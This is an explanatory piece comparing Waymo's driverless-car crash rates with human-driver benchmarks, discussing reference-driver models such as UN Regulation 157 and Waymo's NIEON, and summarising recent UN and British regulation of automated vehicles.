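Injuries are common enough to compare. The latest peer-reviewed comparison of crash types, by Kusano and colleagues at Waymo (2025), covers 56.7 million miles. Waymo has since updated the figures using the same methods. Teoh and colleagues at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) made an independent estimate covering 2021 to 2024, which had not been peer-reviewed when they published it in July 2026. They read the crash narratives and judged which crashes a reasonable person would have reported to the police.

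| Source and outcome | Driverless miles | Waymo crashes per million miles | Human crashes per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo: any injury | 271.3 million | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Waymo: any airbag deployed | 271.3 million | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
| Waymo: serious injury or death | 271.3 million | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |
| IIHS: serious enough to report | 50 million | 1.28 | 4.06 | −68% |
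| IIHS: reportable, with injury | 50 million | 0.28 | 1.49 | −81% |

The serious-injury figure corresponds to about 3 crashes, where human drivers would have had about 58. With only 3 crashes, the 95% interval for the expected number is 0.6 to 8.8, and even the upper end is about 85% below the human figure.

Estimating the human crash rate involves more judgement. Waymo raises the human injury rate to allow for the 32% of injury crashes that people don't report, which changes its estimated reduction in injury crashes from about 74% to 82%. It also weights the human figures toward the parts of each city where its cars drive most. Teoh and colleagues used whole metropolitan areas, so their San Francisco figures include Oakland. Waymo's human benchmark for injury crashes in San Francisco is 6.71 per million miles and theirs is 1.27, partly because of these choices and partly because the periods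 and definitions differ. The size of the estimated reduction therefore depends heavily on the benchmark, but Waymo's crash rate is well below the human rate in both analyses.

Teoh and colleagues' city results vary more. For all reportable crashes, Waymo's rate was 76% lower than the human rate in Phoenix, 71% lower in Los Angeles and only 35% lower in San Francisco. In Austin it was 3% higher, but that figure is based on two crashes in about half a million miles. Teoh and colleagues also note that about half of the Waymo cars in these crashes were empty, which reduces injuries without improving driving. Empty cars can't explain Waymo's airbag figures, because airbags deploy in them too.

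Waymo's data by crash type are more relevant to a planner that has to deal with other drivers. Waymo had 15 injury crashes between vehicles at intersections, 96% fewer than the 404 human drivers would have had. It had 88 rear-end injury crashes, only 48% fewer than the 169 human drivers would have had, and these made up nearly half of all its injury crashes. Teoh and colleagues found that Waymo cars hit the vehicle in front at a rate 91% below that of human drivers. Their rate of being hit from behind was 40% lower, but with only 13 crashes, that difference could be due to chance.

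*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) compared the types of crash across all the companies that report to NHTSA. In the more serious rear-end crashes, the automated car hit the other vehicle about once for every eight times it was hit. In sideswipes between vehicles going the same way, the automated car was standing still in 65% of cases, compared with 6% for human-driven cars. Most of the companies don't publish their mileage, so these figures can't show whether automated cars crash more or less often, but they suggest that much of the remaining risk comes from how people drive around these cars, including stopped ones. Jang used a language model to classify the crashes from the companies' own descriptions. It chose the right crash type about 74% of the time, so small differences between types mean little. The rear-end result and the share of stationary cars don't rely on the model's reading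 of who hit whom.

These rates omit some crashes. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* reviews 78 crashes of driverless Waymo cars between August 2025 and March 2026 that caused an injury or set off an airbag. In one, an SUV entering a freeway tried to drive around a Waymo car and hit a pickup truck, which went through a railing and fell more than 15 feet. Waymo's comparison counts only crashes in which someone or something touches its car. Police data on human-driven cars have the same limit, so the comparison is consistent. But if an automated car's unusual driving provokes more crashes between other road users, the comparison will miss them.

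Zipper (2026), in *We Still Don't Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers*, argues that the question remains open and that there are many better ways to prevent fatal crashes. He has a good case on deaths, given what Waymo says about its mileage. On injuries, Waymo's figures and the IIHS study agree, which is strong evidence that Waymo's cars crash less than the average driver in the cities where they operate. But this is little evidence about Waymo's cars in snow or about other companies, whose mileage is mostly secret.

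The group Impact NYC has claimed that Waymo has a higher rate of crashes with serious injuries or deaths than New York's for-hire drivers. Miller (2026) disputes this. By Waymo's count, its cars have one such crash per 90 million miles. To beat that rate, for-hire drivers would have to drive about 19 times as far between serious crashes as the average driver in Waymo's benchmark. That is hard to believe unless the two sides counted different crashes.

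### Attentive drivers as a standard

A reference driver is a modelled human whose performance an automated car should match. It sets a higher standard than average human driving, which includes driving while drunk, tired or looking at a phone. UN Regulation 157, the rule for automated lane-keeping, uses a "competent and careful" driver to separate the collisions the system should prevent from those it can't. When another car cuts in, this driver notices the danger once that car has moved 0.375 metres from the middle of its lane. The driver then takes 0.4 seconds to judge the risk and 0.75 seconds to start braking, and 0.6 seconds later reaches full braking of 0.774 g (7.6 m/s²).

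If the other car is travelling 10 m/s slower, the gap shrinks by 11.5 metres before the reference driver brakes and by another 9.5 metres during braking. The driver therefore avoids a collision if the gap was more than 21 metres when the danger became noticeable. The model assumes a dry road, a driver who is awake and looking ahead, and braking without steering. It also uses the same response time for every driver, however obvious or confusing the situation is.

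Waymo's reference driver is "non-impaired with eyes on the conflict", or NIEON. Engström, Liu and colleagues developed its model of response timing, in which a driver begins with an expectation, such as that the car ahead will keep moving, and responds after seeing enough evidence against it. The driver responds sooner when the car ahead brakes hard than when it drifts slowly out of its lane, because the evidence builds up faster. This is more realistic than a fixed reaction time, but someone has to judge what a driver would have expected and when the evidence began to contradict it.

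Waymo uses the NIEON driver to assess collision avoidance, not to calculate a crash rate, because nobody knows how many miles people drive in that state. For the same reason, a fleet that beats the average driver may not beat a careful one. Suppose impaired and distracted driving makes up 10% of miles and 40% of crashes. The remaining drivers then crash at 67% of the average rate. A fleet at 32% of the average, as in the IIHS study, would still have less than half their rate. But if impaired and distracted driving caused 75% of crashes, careful drivers would be at 28% of the average and the fleet would be slightly worse than they are. (The percentages for impaired and distracted driving are invented.)

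A reference driver is also a poor model for simulated drivers. It describes how well the automated car should respond, but many drivers around the car take much longer than 1.15 seconds to brake. A simulator that gave every driver the reference response would miss the crashes that depend on slower responses.

### What regulators ask for

On 24 June 2026, the UN forum for vehicle regulations adopted its first global rules for fully driverless systems, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). The rules consist of a UN Regulation, which GlobalAutoRegs (2026) lists as number 185, and a parallel Global Technical Regulation. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), the proposal for the Global Technical Regulation requires manufacturers to run a safety management system and test the vehicle in simulation, on tracks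 and on real roads. They must also present a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the system can drive safely, and monitor and report on the vehicles after they enter service.

Combining simulation with track and road tests makes sense because simulation can cover rare events, while track and road tests can reveal errors in the simulated drivers. But simulation isn't an independent test of the planner if the manufacturer used the same driver model for both, so an assessor should ask where the simulated drivers came from. The FIA, which represents motoring organisations, calls the rules the beginning of an evolving framework and not a definitive validation of the technology.

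Great Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires self-driving vehicles to be at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers". The government published draft safety principles on 17 June 2026, and *Automated vehicles* (2026) explains that they will help decide whether a vehicle can go on public roads. The consultation on the ten principles closed on 9 September, according to CMS's *UK Government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles*. The government based the draft on five kinds of behaviour, which *New consultation on draft statutory statement of safety principles for automated vehicles* lists as vehicle control, anticipating and reacting to hazards, obeying traffic rules, interacting with other road users, and adapting to road conditions.

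A manufacturer can't meet the British standard just by showing that its cars crash less often than the average driver, since careful and competent drivers probably do too. It would need evidence about particular situations. For merging, that could include how often other drivers have to brake hard for the car, compared with how often they have to brake hard for careful human drivers merging into similar gaps.
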